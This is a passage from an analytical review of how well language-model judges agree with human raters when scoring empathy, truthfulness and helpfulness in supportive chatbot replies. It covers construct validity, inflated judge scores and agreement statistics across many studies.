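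That gives the chatbot a total of 3 out of 6. When Sharma and colleagues applied a trained classifier to 235,000 exchanges on the peer-support platform TalkLife, the average total was 1.09, so the chatbot would look unusually empathetic there. Its false claim about antibiotics doesn't lower its score. A reply that only stated the correct fact would get 0, because EPITOME counts replies that give only information or advice as showing no empathy.

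The total also doesn't show what kind of empathy a reply expresses. A reply containing only "Are you feeling alone right now?" gets the same total as one containing only "I feel really sad for you".

### Four tests of construct validity

Researchers look for four kinds of evidence that a score has construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is named after:

- It agrees with other measures of the same quality.
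- It can be told apart from scores for different qualities.
- It changes when the quality changes, and only then.
- It predicts outcomes that the quality should affect, such as a drop in distress.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check both that measures of the same trait agree and that measures of different traits are distinct. Suppose two judges each score the same replies for empathy and helpfulness. The correlation between the two judges' empathy scores should be clearly above zero. It should also be higher than the correlation between one judge's empathy scores and the other's helpfulness scores, and higher than the correlation between a single judge's empathy and helpfulness scores. Halo makes the last condition hard to meet, because a judge's overall impression of a reply affects both scores and raises the correlation between them.

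*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports 360 of these checks on the personality traits of AI-simulated users. Different methods of measuring the same trait agreed in 99% of the checks, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have accepted almost every measure. Only 68% of the checks met all three conditions.

Some correlation between qualities is legitimate, as it was between the essay criteria in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Questions about empathy can also overlap so much that they add little. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found this for eight of the nine questions in one framework.

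### Comfort and agreement

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotional support is one quality or several. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

Two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then checked each reply for nine behaviours and rated the strength of any they found from 1 to 4. Both judges returned usable scores for 8,930 replies. Chi and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores and used factor analysis, which groups behaviours whose scores tend to rise and fall together. They found three groups, or factors. The loading in the table shows how strongly each behaviour is associated with its factor.

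| Factor | Behaviour | What the reply does | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | Treats the user's feelings as understandable | .76 |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment | Calms intense emotion | .84 |
| Soothe | Esteem support | Affirms the user's worth or competence | .74 |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers another interpretation of events | .77 |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation | Explains the reaction in psychological terms | .89 |
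| Reframe | Moral discordance | Disputes the user's view of who is to blame | .49 |
| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agrees with the user's view of who is to blame | .82 |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | Treats the user's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact | .82 |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | Raises the emotional intensity | .60 |

Soothe and Endorse correlated at only .04, so how comforting a reply was had almost no relation to how far it agreed with the user's account. Reframe correlated at .31 with Soothe and −.10 with Endorse.

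Part of this separation comes from the rubric, which instructs judges that emotional validation concerns feelings, not who was right. But the two factors were nearly independent even though each judge scored all nine behaviours in one pass, which tends to let one score influence the others (the halo effect). Judges can evidently distinguish comfort from agreement when the rubric makes the distinction.

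An ordinary empathy rubric may not distinguish between acknowledging a person's feelings and endorsing their beliefs. Suppose a woman writes that her sister skipped her birthday because the sister has never cared about her. One reply says that it makes sense to feel hurt. Another says the same and adds that the sister clearly doesn't respect her, though nobody in the conversation knows that. A judge told to reward "validation" could give the second reply the higher score. The flu reply similarly comforts the man while accepting his mistaken belief that antibiotics would have helped his mother. It could have comforted him better by telling him that they would not have helped and that he did not fail her.

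Combining comfort and agreement into one score can change which chatbot ranks first. Compared with no instructions, the friend persona raised Soothe by 0.35 standard deviations and Endorse by 0.21, while the therapist persona raised Soothe by 0.48 and lowered Endorse by 0.10. The therapist ranks first on Soothe alone, but the friend would lead by 0.28 to 0.19 if an empathy score weighted the two equally. The order reverses once Endorse makes up about 30% of the score. The therapist's lead on Soothe is uncertain, because it was no longer reliable after Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length. The same adjustment increased the difference in Endorse.

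Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, found a case in which an average hid a large change. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score emotional-support conversations on nine qualities, each from 1 to 10. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for holding back unwanted advice fell by 2.44 points, but the average of all nine scores fell by only 0.32.

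Chi and colleagues note that moral agreement may be right for someone who has been treated unfairly, so endorsement isn't always a fault. They did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. Unlike a merged score, a separate score lets a developer check whether the agreement was justified.

### Who notices endorsement

Chi and colleagues checked the judges by having two clinically trained annotators score 60 of the replies without knowing the persona or the judges' scores. They also recruited 94 US adults with no special training. The table gives weighted kappa for each factor.

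| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | .80 | .69 | .40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the experts' average | .67 | .71 | .63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the experts' average | .72 | .65 | .65 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 | .76 | .78 | .75 |
| Lay raters' average and the experts' average | .53 | .51 | .41 |

The experts agreed least about Endorse, and with so few replies their true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from .04 to .64. The judges' higher figures for Endorse don't mean that they outperformed the experts, because averaging two experts' scores removes some of their individual quirks. Chi and colleagues also chose replies that covered the full range of Endorse scores, which tends to raise agreement, so the judges might do worse on an ordinary sample.

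Both experts marked an Endorse behaviour as present in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters spotted it in 18 of them, or 60%. When both experts marked one as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay raters gave the three personas similar helpfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4: 2.73 for no instructions, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings have a blind spot for endorsement, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and the lay raters did little better on Reframe, catching 67%. The similar helpfulness ratings are also less surprising than they look, because the friend and therapist personas differed on Endorse by only about 0.3 standard deviations across the full set of replies, so many pairs of replies would have endorsed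 to a similar degree. A stronger test would compare the helpfulness ratings of replies that endorse heavily with those of replies that don't endorse at all. Still, a developer who calibrates an empathy judge to untrained raters shouldn't expect them to catch every case of endorsement.

### Noticing relevant changes

A valid judge should ignore edits that leave a quality unchanged and respond to edits that change it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure these two abilities separately:

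S = probability that the verdict stays the same after an irrelevant edit

R = probability that the verdict changes after a relevant edit

A judge that gives every reply the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Both judges are useless, and S and R average 0.5 for each, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately. Most research on judge bias concerns S, since it tests whether judges react to things like formatting.

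Chen and colleagues used edited sentences to test seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some relevant edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim stronger, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Irrelevant edits changed the format, word order or formality. Three people decided whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed, and the researchers kept 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits.

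Chen and colleagues turned each judge's graded scores into verdicts, using a separate cut-off for each judge. They kept S at 0.90 or above to compare the judges at similar levels of stability. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges ignored about 95% of the irrelevant edits but missed about two-thirds of the relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. The judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength (0.383 against 0.262), and they detected removed hedges least often (0.210).

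These figures probably understate what the judges detected, because a score change that didn't cross the cut-off counted as a missed edit. Most of the seven judges were also small or inexpensive models. Chen and colleagues left out the padding edits because the human annotators disagreed about whether padding changed the claims, so S doesn't cover length here.

A tester could use the same method on empathy scores, though the 0.319 figure doesn't apply to them. For example, the tester could change "guilty" to "angry" in a reply to the man with the sick mother, so that the reply misreads him, and check whether the empathy score falls. The tester would also need new irrelevant edits, because a more formal tone leaves a scientific claim intact but can make a message of sympathy colder.

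A simpler test is to hide the user's message. A reply shows understanding only in relation to what the person said, so a judge should do much worse without that message. Sharma and colleagues ran this test on their EPITOME classifier by retraining it on the replies alone. Its accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points across the three components and two platforms. A stricter measure, which gives rare scores as much weight as common ones, fell by up to 8 points. The classifier had therefore learned mostly to recognise empathetic-sounding language. Some of its errors reflect this, such as counting the all-purpose phrase "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites earlier work that also found models tend to ignore the speaker's context. Current judges may make more use of the user's message, which a developer can test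 by pairing good replies with the wrong messages.

### Agreement among language models

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether their nine-quality rubric measured good emotional support or only the preferences of their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave 50 conversations to four other models, without the rubric, and asked each model to give every conversation one overall empathy score from 1 to 10. The average of their scores had a rank correlation of .748 with the rubric scores. Huang and colleagues argue that models from different companies, with no shared rubric, would not agree this well if the rubric scores reflected only one judge's preferences about style.

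The check makes a preference peculiar to Claude Sonnet 4.6 less likely, but it can't rule out one that all the models share. Developers train many models on similar text and similar human ratings, so the models may have learned to favour the same soothing phrases. If every rater gives higher scores to "that sounds incredibly hard", they will agree on which conversations are best whether or not the phrase helped anyone. The individual results fit either explanation. The closest match came from Claude Opus 4.7 (.726), which is from the judge's own family, and the weakest from DeepSeek-V3 (.474). GPT-5.4 Pro, at .640, gave usable scores for only 27 of the 50 conversations.

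We need evidence from people to distinguish between these explanations, and Huang and colleagues report some. They applied the rubric to conversations from ESConv, in which human volunteers supported people with real problems. Four judges from different families agreed well on 74 of these conversations, with pairwise correlations of .62 to .85. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's rubric scores with the participants' own ratings of 65 conversations.

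| Participants' measure | Correlation with the rubric |
|---|---|
| Supporter's rating of how relevant their own replies were | .41 |
| Seeker's rating of the supporter's relevance | .33 |
| Seeker's rating of the supporter's empathy | .19 |
| Drop in the seeker's emotional intensity | .05 |

The judges agreed with each other far more than they agreed with the people seeking support. The rubric also correlated less with the seekers' empathy ratings than with their relevance ratings, although it is meant to measure something closer to empathy. This evidence is weak because most participants gave ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves little variation to predict, and because with 65 conversations a correlation of .19 could easily reflect a true value of zero or of .4.

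Huang and colleagues respond that people agree only modestly about the quality of such conversations, at around .45, so human ratings can't serve as a firm standard. This low agreement is a fair reason not to expect a correlation near 1 with human ratings, but it doesn't make agreement among models evidence about empathy.

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) provides better support. People chose the better of two conversations, and the resulting ranking of 150 conversations correlated at .75 with the language models' empathy scores. So people share the models' preferences at least partly. However, these people were observers, not participants in the conversations, and they may like the same soothing phrases that the models score highly. Agreement on one quality also does not guarantee agreement on another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument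 Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and judge ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour and found correlations of .60 for guardedness but only .14 for deference.

### Whose verdict is the reference?

Outcomes can't always settle disagreements between raters, because outcomes can conflict too. On TalkLife, Sharma and colleagues found that people were 79% more likely to follow a supporter after a reply with some empathy than after one with none. Strong emotional reactions and interpretations went with more likes. Strong explorations went with 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies, perhaps because people answer a question instead of liking it. A developer would therefore conclude that asking questions is bad support if the outcome were likes, but good support if it were replies. People may also like replies that agree with them, so likes can't show whether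 a score counts agreement as empathy.

Observers and recipients often rate AI replies highly. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people compare AI and human replies to other people's experiences. The participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when trained crisis responders had written the human ones.

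In four studies, Wenger and colleagues also let participants choose whether they wanted a reply from a person or from GPT-4o. Participants knew which was which, and they then rated the reply they received. The table shows AI's lead in rating points.

| Study | Situation | Chose the human | AI's lead in empathy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Imagined | 57.8% | 0.83 |
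| 3 | Imagined, with human replies selected for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | From the participant's own life | 58.4% | 0.26 |

(The figure for Study 1 combines empathy with related ratings, such as feeling comforted.)

People choose human empathy more often but rate AI empathy higher, a pattern Wenger and colleagues call the AI empathy choice paradox. The preference for humans is modest, and about a quarter of participants in Studies 1 and 4 chose AI most of the time. This preference may be part of a general reluctance to rely on AI. Lack of experience with AI is a less likely explanation, because Daryl Cameron says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that frequent AI users did not tend to choose AI empathy more often. Participants rated AI replies only after choosing AI, so they may have been more open to them. However, Wenger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that assigned people to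 a source at random and also found higher ratings for AI replies.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Participants chose a source before reading the reply, so their choice reflected their view of who should comfort them, whereas the ratings were of the reply itself. A judge that reads only text might learn to predict the ratings, but nothing in the text would explain the choice.

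Participants also rated separately whether a reply was empathetic and whether it made them feel heard. The ratings formed two distinct factors, but AI's lead was almost the same on both. How empathetic a recipient finds a reply may therefore be a reasonable guide to how it made them feel, at least right after reading. AI's advantage was less consistent for authenticity and for feeling connected to the responder.

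A developer therefore has to choose the reference that fits the claim. Recipients are the best source on whether a reply made them feel heard, and trained raters can better judge whether it endorsed an unproven belief. The man in the flu example might report that the chatbot understood him, while a trained rater marks the same reply down for accepting his mistake. Averaging their scores would hide both his feeling of being understood and the rater's objection. If a judge's scores match only observers' ratings of the text, "expressed empathy" is a more accurate label than "empathy".

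## How closely do AI and human raters agree on each value?

### Empathy: a judge against three experts

The most detailed comparison of AI and human raters on expressed empathy is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Kumar and colleagues used 200 English conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support, with 50 from each of four collections. Each collection had its own set of questions, such as EPITOME's three components, for a total of 21 questions on scales of three to seven points.

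Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, answered every question. Two are senior professors, and the third had trained with one of them. Crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) had already rated three of the collections, and Kumar and colleagues recruited more for the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions as the experts and performed similarly, so the main results use only Gemini. Its prompt explained empathic communication and included three examples with expert scores.

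The median weighted kappa across the 21 questions was .58 between experts, .60 between Gemini and the experts, and .33 between the crowd and the experts.

Gemini did not outperform the experts, although .60 is higher than .58. The .58 compares one expert with another, while the .60 compares Gemini with the median of all three experts' ratings, which is an easier target. For correlations and averages, a formula gives the size of the advantage:

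correlation with the average of k raters = correlation with one rater × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between raters. With three raters and a ρ of .58, the multiplier is 1.18. Dividing .60 by 1.18 gives about .51, or 88% of the experts' .58. This is a rough estimate, because Kumar and colleagues used medians and kappas. It fits Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), which marked the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and said the models judged empathy "almost as well as human experts".

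The experts could probably have agreed more if they had trained together. They worked from a brief overview, whereas researchers in their field usually train raters together until they reach a minimum level of agreement, so Kumar and colleagues call the agreement figures for the experts a lower bound. The study also used only conversations in which a person had written the supportive replies, so it doesn't show how well Gemini scores a chatbot's replies.

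### Agreement depends on the question

Agreement differs greatly between questions, which the medians don't show. The table gives weighted kappa for eight of the 21 questions. The first column of figures shows the middle value of the three expert pairs.

| What the question asks about | Expert with expert | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | .69 | .86 | .43 |
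| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | .76 | .76 | .51 |
| Giving practical advice | .77 | .74 | .34 |
| Giving emotional support | .59 | .75 | .33 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person | .29 | .59 | .37 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | .43 | .59 | .14 |
| Understanding the person's feelings (one broad empathy question) | .53 | .35 | .15 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | .49 | .17 | .12 |

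The experts agreed most about things a reader can point to, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less about whether a reply showed understanding, which requires guessing the supporter's intentions or the other person's reaction. Gemini tended to agree with the experts more on questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between these two kinds of agreement was .67 for Gemini and .17 for the crowd.

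The last two rows matter most for an empathy judge. The broad question most resembles a typical one-score empathy rubric, and Gemini reached only .35 on it, even though the experts agreed moderately well with each other. Questions about specific behaviours mostly produced better agreement, but they came from other collections, whose conversations may also have been easier to rate.

Gemini's worst result was on dismissed emotions. Part of the reason may be that few supporters were dismissive, since kappa tends to be low when most replies get the same rating. But the experts reached .49 on the same conversations, so rarity can't explain all of Gemini's shortfall. A developer who wants to catch dismissive replies should test for them separately, because a judge can recognise support and still miss dismissiveness.

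The 21 questions also overlap. Kumar and colleagues measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²). R² is the share of the variation in one question's ratings that the other questions predict, so a factor above 10 means they predict more than 90% of it. The experts' ratings exceeded 10 on all three questions in one collection and on eight of nine in another. Those nine ask whether the person would feel, for example, understood, validated or accepted, and the experts gave them nearly interchangeable answers. Since the nine make up 43% of the questions, the medians partly count one general impression several times.

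### The crowd was closer to the recipients

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of the four crowdworkers, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, one thought it showed understanding, and one agreed with the experts.

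In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in that way. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions. A little training doesn't seem to solve the problem. The EPITOME crowdworkers had up to an hour of it, but their kappa with the experts was only .51 on whether a reply explored the person's feelings, compared with .76 between experts.

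Yet the crowd agreed more than the experts did with the people who received the replies. In one collection, recipients had rated their own experience on six of the questions, and their median kappa was .33 with the crowd and .11 with the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both have given generous scores out of politeness. Weighted kappa tends to be higher when two raters use the same part of the scale, so shared generosity would raise it.

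On those six questions, Gemini's kappa with the crowd was only .06 to .13. Gemini rated like the experts, whose ratings matched the recipients' poorly, so it probably would not have predicted the recipients' ratings well either. Rubric scores in ESConv were also only weakly related to seekers' own ratings, which is consistent with this.

### Inflated empathy scores for chatbots

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, tested AI judges on MentalAlign-70k, a dataset of 1,000 mental-health conversations, each with one human reply and nine from chatbots. Three raters with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same replies.

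Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over all the conversations and calculated two intraclass correlations from the averages. The consistency correlation ignores constant inflation, while the absolute agreement correlation counts it as disagreement. The table gives the range across the four judges.

| Quality | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus human average |
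|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | .84 to .91 | .29 to .50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | .73 to .90 | .39 to .74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Informativeness | .86 to .92 | .68 to .92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Safety | .26 to .69 | .12 to .60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

All four AI judges scored empathy higher than the human raters did. GPT-4o's average was 4.78, compared with 3.96 for the human raters. The judges still ranked the chatbots in roughly the right order, although nine chatbots are too few to be sure. GPT-4o's consistency for empathy was .84, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from .33 to .89.

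Even a judge that ranks chatbots well may be a poor guide to a single reply. Badawi and colleagues also report mean squared errors, which are far too large to come from the chatbots' averages and so must describe single replies. A mean squared error splits into two parts:

mean squared error = (average inflation)² + variance of the remaining errors

GPT-4o's mean squared error on empathy is 1.39, of which 0.67 comes from average inflation and 0.72 from other differences from the human scores. If a developer subtracted the average inflation from every score, a typical score would still differ from the human one by √0.72, or about 0.85 points on a five-point scale. The equivalent figure for informativeness is 0.86, so the judges' better results there come mainly from lower inflation.

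Some of that 0.85 comes from the human raters' own inconsistency. Badawi and colleagues estimate that rating took 5 to 10 minutes per conversation and 80 to 170 hours in total, which implies that one person rated each conversation. Any quirk in that person's ratings therefore counts as an error by the AI judge.

In a Japanese study, *EmplifAI* (She, Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues, 2026), the direction of the error depended on the chatbot. Chatbots wrote short dialogues between a supporter and a patient with a chronic illness. Gemini 2.5 Flash and groups of three crowdworkers scored 100 dialogues from each chatbot on seven qualities. The table shows the results for general empathy on a five-point scale.

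| Chatbot | Gemini's average | Crowdworkers' average | Correlation across dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | None (Gemini always gave 5) |
| DeepSeek, 32B version | 4.25 | 4.04 | .72 |
| LLM-jp 13B, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | .61 |
| Swallow 8B, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | .46 |

Gemini rated the strong chatbots higher than people did and the weak ones lower. It put o3-pro three-quarters of a point ahead of DeepSeek, while people rated the two equally. When She and colleagues read the dialogues with the largest disagreements, they found that Gemini had rewarded polite, accurate replies with sensible advice. The crowdworkers wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress and gave lower scores when o3-pro pointed out a patient's mistake and moved on to fixing it.

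The correlations may overstate how closely the AI and human raters agree. Dialogues in the wrong format automatically got the lowest score, and a few of these can produce a high correlation on any quality. DeepSeek's correlations were substantial on all seven qualities, from .59 for harmlessness to .79 for consistency with the context, which is the pattern such dialogues would produce.

### Newer empathy judges

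Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* offers a comparison with models from 2026. Three students with some psychology training rated 50 utterances by real therapists on each component of empathy, and GPT-4o mini scored the same utterances.

| Component | Students with each other | GPT-4o mini with students |
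|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | .63 | .60 |
| Interpretations | .76 | .75 |
| Explorations | .83 | .73 |

These figures are intraclass correlations for averaged ratings, which are higher than those for single ratings. The students' .76, for example, corresponds to about .52 for one student, so it doesn't show that they agreed better than Kumar and colleagues' experts. This version of the correlation also counts inflation as error but doesn't measure it separately.

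In June 2026, the researchers ran five newer models with the same prompts. Averaged over the three components, agreement rose from .70 for GPT-4o mini to .77 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, .80 for GPT-5.5, .82 for Claude Opus 4.8 and .84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With so few utterances, the order of the newer models could be due to chance, but all five had higher agreement than GPT-4o mini. Results from older judges may therefore understate how well current ones perform. The 2026 judges that Chi and colleagues used to score comfort in chatbots' replies also came close to expert agreement. Neither result shows whether newer judges have stopped inflating scores.

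### Truthfulness

A truthfulness judge agrees well with people when both can check the reply against a known answer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, GPT-4o and a human rater agreed with a kappa of .81. This is higher than the medians for empathy, but judging a reply "correct" or "incorrect" is a simpler task than giving it a rating.

AI and human raters can agree much less often when there is no fixed answer. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) asked specialists in dietetics and mental health to choose the better of two AI outputs on several criteria. On accuracy, the AI judge agreed with the specialists 80% of the time in mental health but only 56% in dietetics. Random choices would agree about half the time. Instructing the judge to act as an expert raised the dietetics figure to 67% and left the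 mental health figure unchanged. The judge is now at least two years old, so the gap between the two fields is more informative than the exact percentages.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ratings of 1,182 AI answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated every answer, and five models served as judges: GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The rubrics covered task quality (requirements that a rater could verify), linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content). The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

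| Rubric | Human with human | Judge with human | Judge–human as a share of human–human | Judge with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | .474 | .418 | 88% | .530 |
| Hallucinations | .364 | .239 | 66% | .349 |
| Linguistic acceptability | .357 | .207 | 58% | .356 |

Results for hallucination checks, which test truthfulness, look more like those for linguistic acceptability than those for task quality. Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucination and linguistic acceptability as subjective rubrics. One likely reason is that a rater can often check an answer against the user's request, but needs outside knowledge to tell whether a claim about a loan or a medicine is invented. Truthfulness is easy to judge only when the rater has something to check against. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* similarly found that judges without the source document did little better than guessing.

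The human raters may also have been wrong. For empathy, human opinion is a large part of what a developer wants to match, but a claim about a medicine is true or false whatever the raters think. If a judge correctly assesses a claim that all three raters got wrong, its correlation with them falls. The 66% therefore measures how well the judges matched people, and the judges' accuracy could be higher or lower. To measure accuracy, a developer needs labels from people who looked the claims up.

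### Helpfulness

The best-known figure for helpfulness dates back to a 2023 study, cited in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which chatbot's reply was better. A 2025 study found a correlation of .63 between GPT-4 Turbo and human scores on a broad set of tasks, and rubrics written for each task worked better than general ones.

Specialists agree less with judges than those figures suggest. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, the judge's overall preference matched the specialists' 60% of the time in mental health and 64% in dietetics, while the specialists agreed with each other 72% and 75% of the time, respectively. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites higher raw agreement, from .68 to .99, between open models and people on safety-related aspects of medical answers. But those figures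 include agreement by chance, which is high if most answers have no fault.

Studies also define helpfulness differently. Badawi and colleagues define it as reducing distress and improving the user's emotional state. This is close to empathy, which may explain why their judges inflated both scores. Ordinary helpfulness judges rate whether a reply meets the user's request, which is closer to what Badawi and colleagues call informativeness. Three of their four judges inflated that score only slightly.

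*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used three newer judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared their average ratings of 25 models with ratings from 151 people. The quality closest to helpfulness was responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. AI and human ratings of responsiveness had a correlation of .59, but with only 25 models the plausible range runs from .06 to .86. The AI judges were also more sensitive to length. Their ratings of how wordy a model was had a correlation of .87 with its word count, compared with .44 for the human ratings.

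The lowest figures come from Mukherjee and colleagues' second dataset, which contains health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Fourteen AI judges scored the answers for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Averaged over the four rubrics, their correlation with the human scores was .09, compared with .18 between judges. When the judges picked the better of two answers, their kappa was .13 with people and .45 with each other.

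Disagreement among the human raters may partly explain the .09 correlation. Fifteen people rated the answers, but the dataset merges their labels into one score per answer and doesn't record who gave which label, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed with each other. If they hardly agreed, even an excellent AI judge would have had a low correlation with their scores.

### Agreement between judges

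AI judges can agree with each other more than they agree with people, so it is risky for a developer with no human ratings to trust scores just because several judges match. On hallucinations in Mukherjee and colleagues' first dataset, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did (.349 for judges and .364 for people), but the judges' correlation with people was only .239.

Suppose that judges and people all respond to the same underlying quality and that each rater's errors are independent. The correlation between a judge and a person should then be:

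judge–human = √(judge–judge × human–human)

For hallucinations, the formula gives √(.349 × .364), or .36, well above the actual .24. For linguistic acceptability, it gives .36 against an actual .21. The shortfall is smaller for task quality, where it gives .50 against an actual .42.

The judges must therefore have had something in common that they didn't share with the human raters, perhaps a preference for fluent prose or a gap in their knowledge of Indian daily life. The human raters may also have shared a view that the judges lacked. As with Huang and colleagues' empathy scores, we can't tell from the judges' agreement which of these is true. Adding more judges has the same weakness. On both subjective rubrics, even the average of all five judges was further from the human ratings than a single person was.

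*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found a similar pattern when it had the models fill in a questionnaire about their own behaviour. On responsiveness, their answers correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings of the same models. A developer with only the first figure might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The difference between the two correlations is only just statistically significant (p = .04), and the study made several such comparisons, so this is a warning sign rather than firm evidence.

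### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Kumar and colleagues found that AI judges came close to expert agreement on empathy, a subjective quality, while Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges fell far short of human agreement on subjective rubrics. Part of the difference comes from what the judges were compared with. Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges and people one to one. When they compared judges with the average of three people instead, the judges' correlation on task quality rose from .418 to .519, which would put them above the .474 that people reached with each other. Gemini had the same kind of advantage with the empathy experts. Without it, Gemini falls to roughly 88% of expert agreement, still well above 58% or 66%.

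The choice of raters matters more. Gemini's median kappa was .60 with the experts but only .30 with the crowd. If Kumar and colleagues had treated the crowd's ratings as the standard, they would have concluded that Gemini was a poor judge. The raters in the Indian study were not communication experts applying theories of empathy, and may have cared about things the judges' rubrics didn't mention.

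Language may contribute too, since the empathy conversations were in English. It can't be the whole explanation, because judges rating the same answers in the same languages did much better on task quality than on the other two rubrics. The gap between judge–judge and judge–human agreement also ranged from .227 in Bengali to .005 in Telugu. Some languages had as few as 60 answers, so the ranking of languages by this gap is uncertain.

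The rubrics differed as well. Many of the empathy questions named a specific behaviour, and Gemini was given three expert-scored examples before it began. An earlier mental-health study found very little agreement between AI judges and people. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) suggests that that study's ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may explain the low agreement. Gemini's low kappa on the one broad empathy question fits that explanation.

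Finally, people wrote the supportive replies in the empathy study, while AI models wrote the answers in the Indian study. Ordinary people's replies probably range from clumsy to excellent, which makes them easier to tell apart than the uniformly polished replies of good chatbots. In an extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave every o3-pro answer a 5. The .60 figure is a reasonable guide for a judge that uses specific questions to score people's replies in English, but developers who score chatbots should expect less until they have tested the judge on chatbot replies.

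### The figures by statistic

The table groups the results by statistic because a kappa of .60, a correlation of .60 and 60% agreement are different levels of agreement. A dash means there is no matching human figure.

| Statistic | What the raters scored | Judge | Judge with humans | Humans with each other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, median of 21 questions | Empathy, human-written replies | Gemini 2.5 Pro | .60 (with the median of three experts) | .58 (between two experts) | Kumar and colleagues |
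| Kappa | Correct or incorrect, with known answers | GPT-4o | .81 | – | *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* |
| Intraclass correlation, averaged ratings | Three components of therapists' empathy | GPT-4o mini | .60 to .75 | .63 to .83 | *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* |
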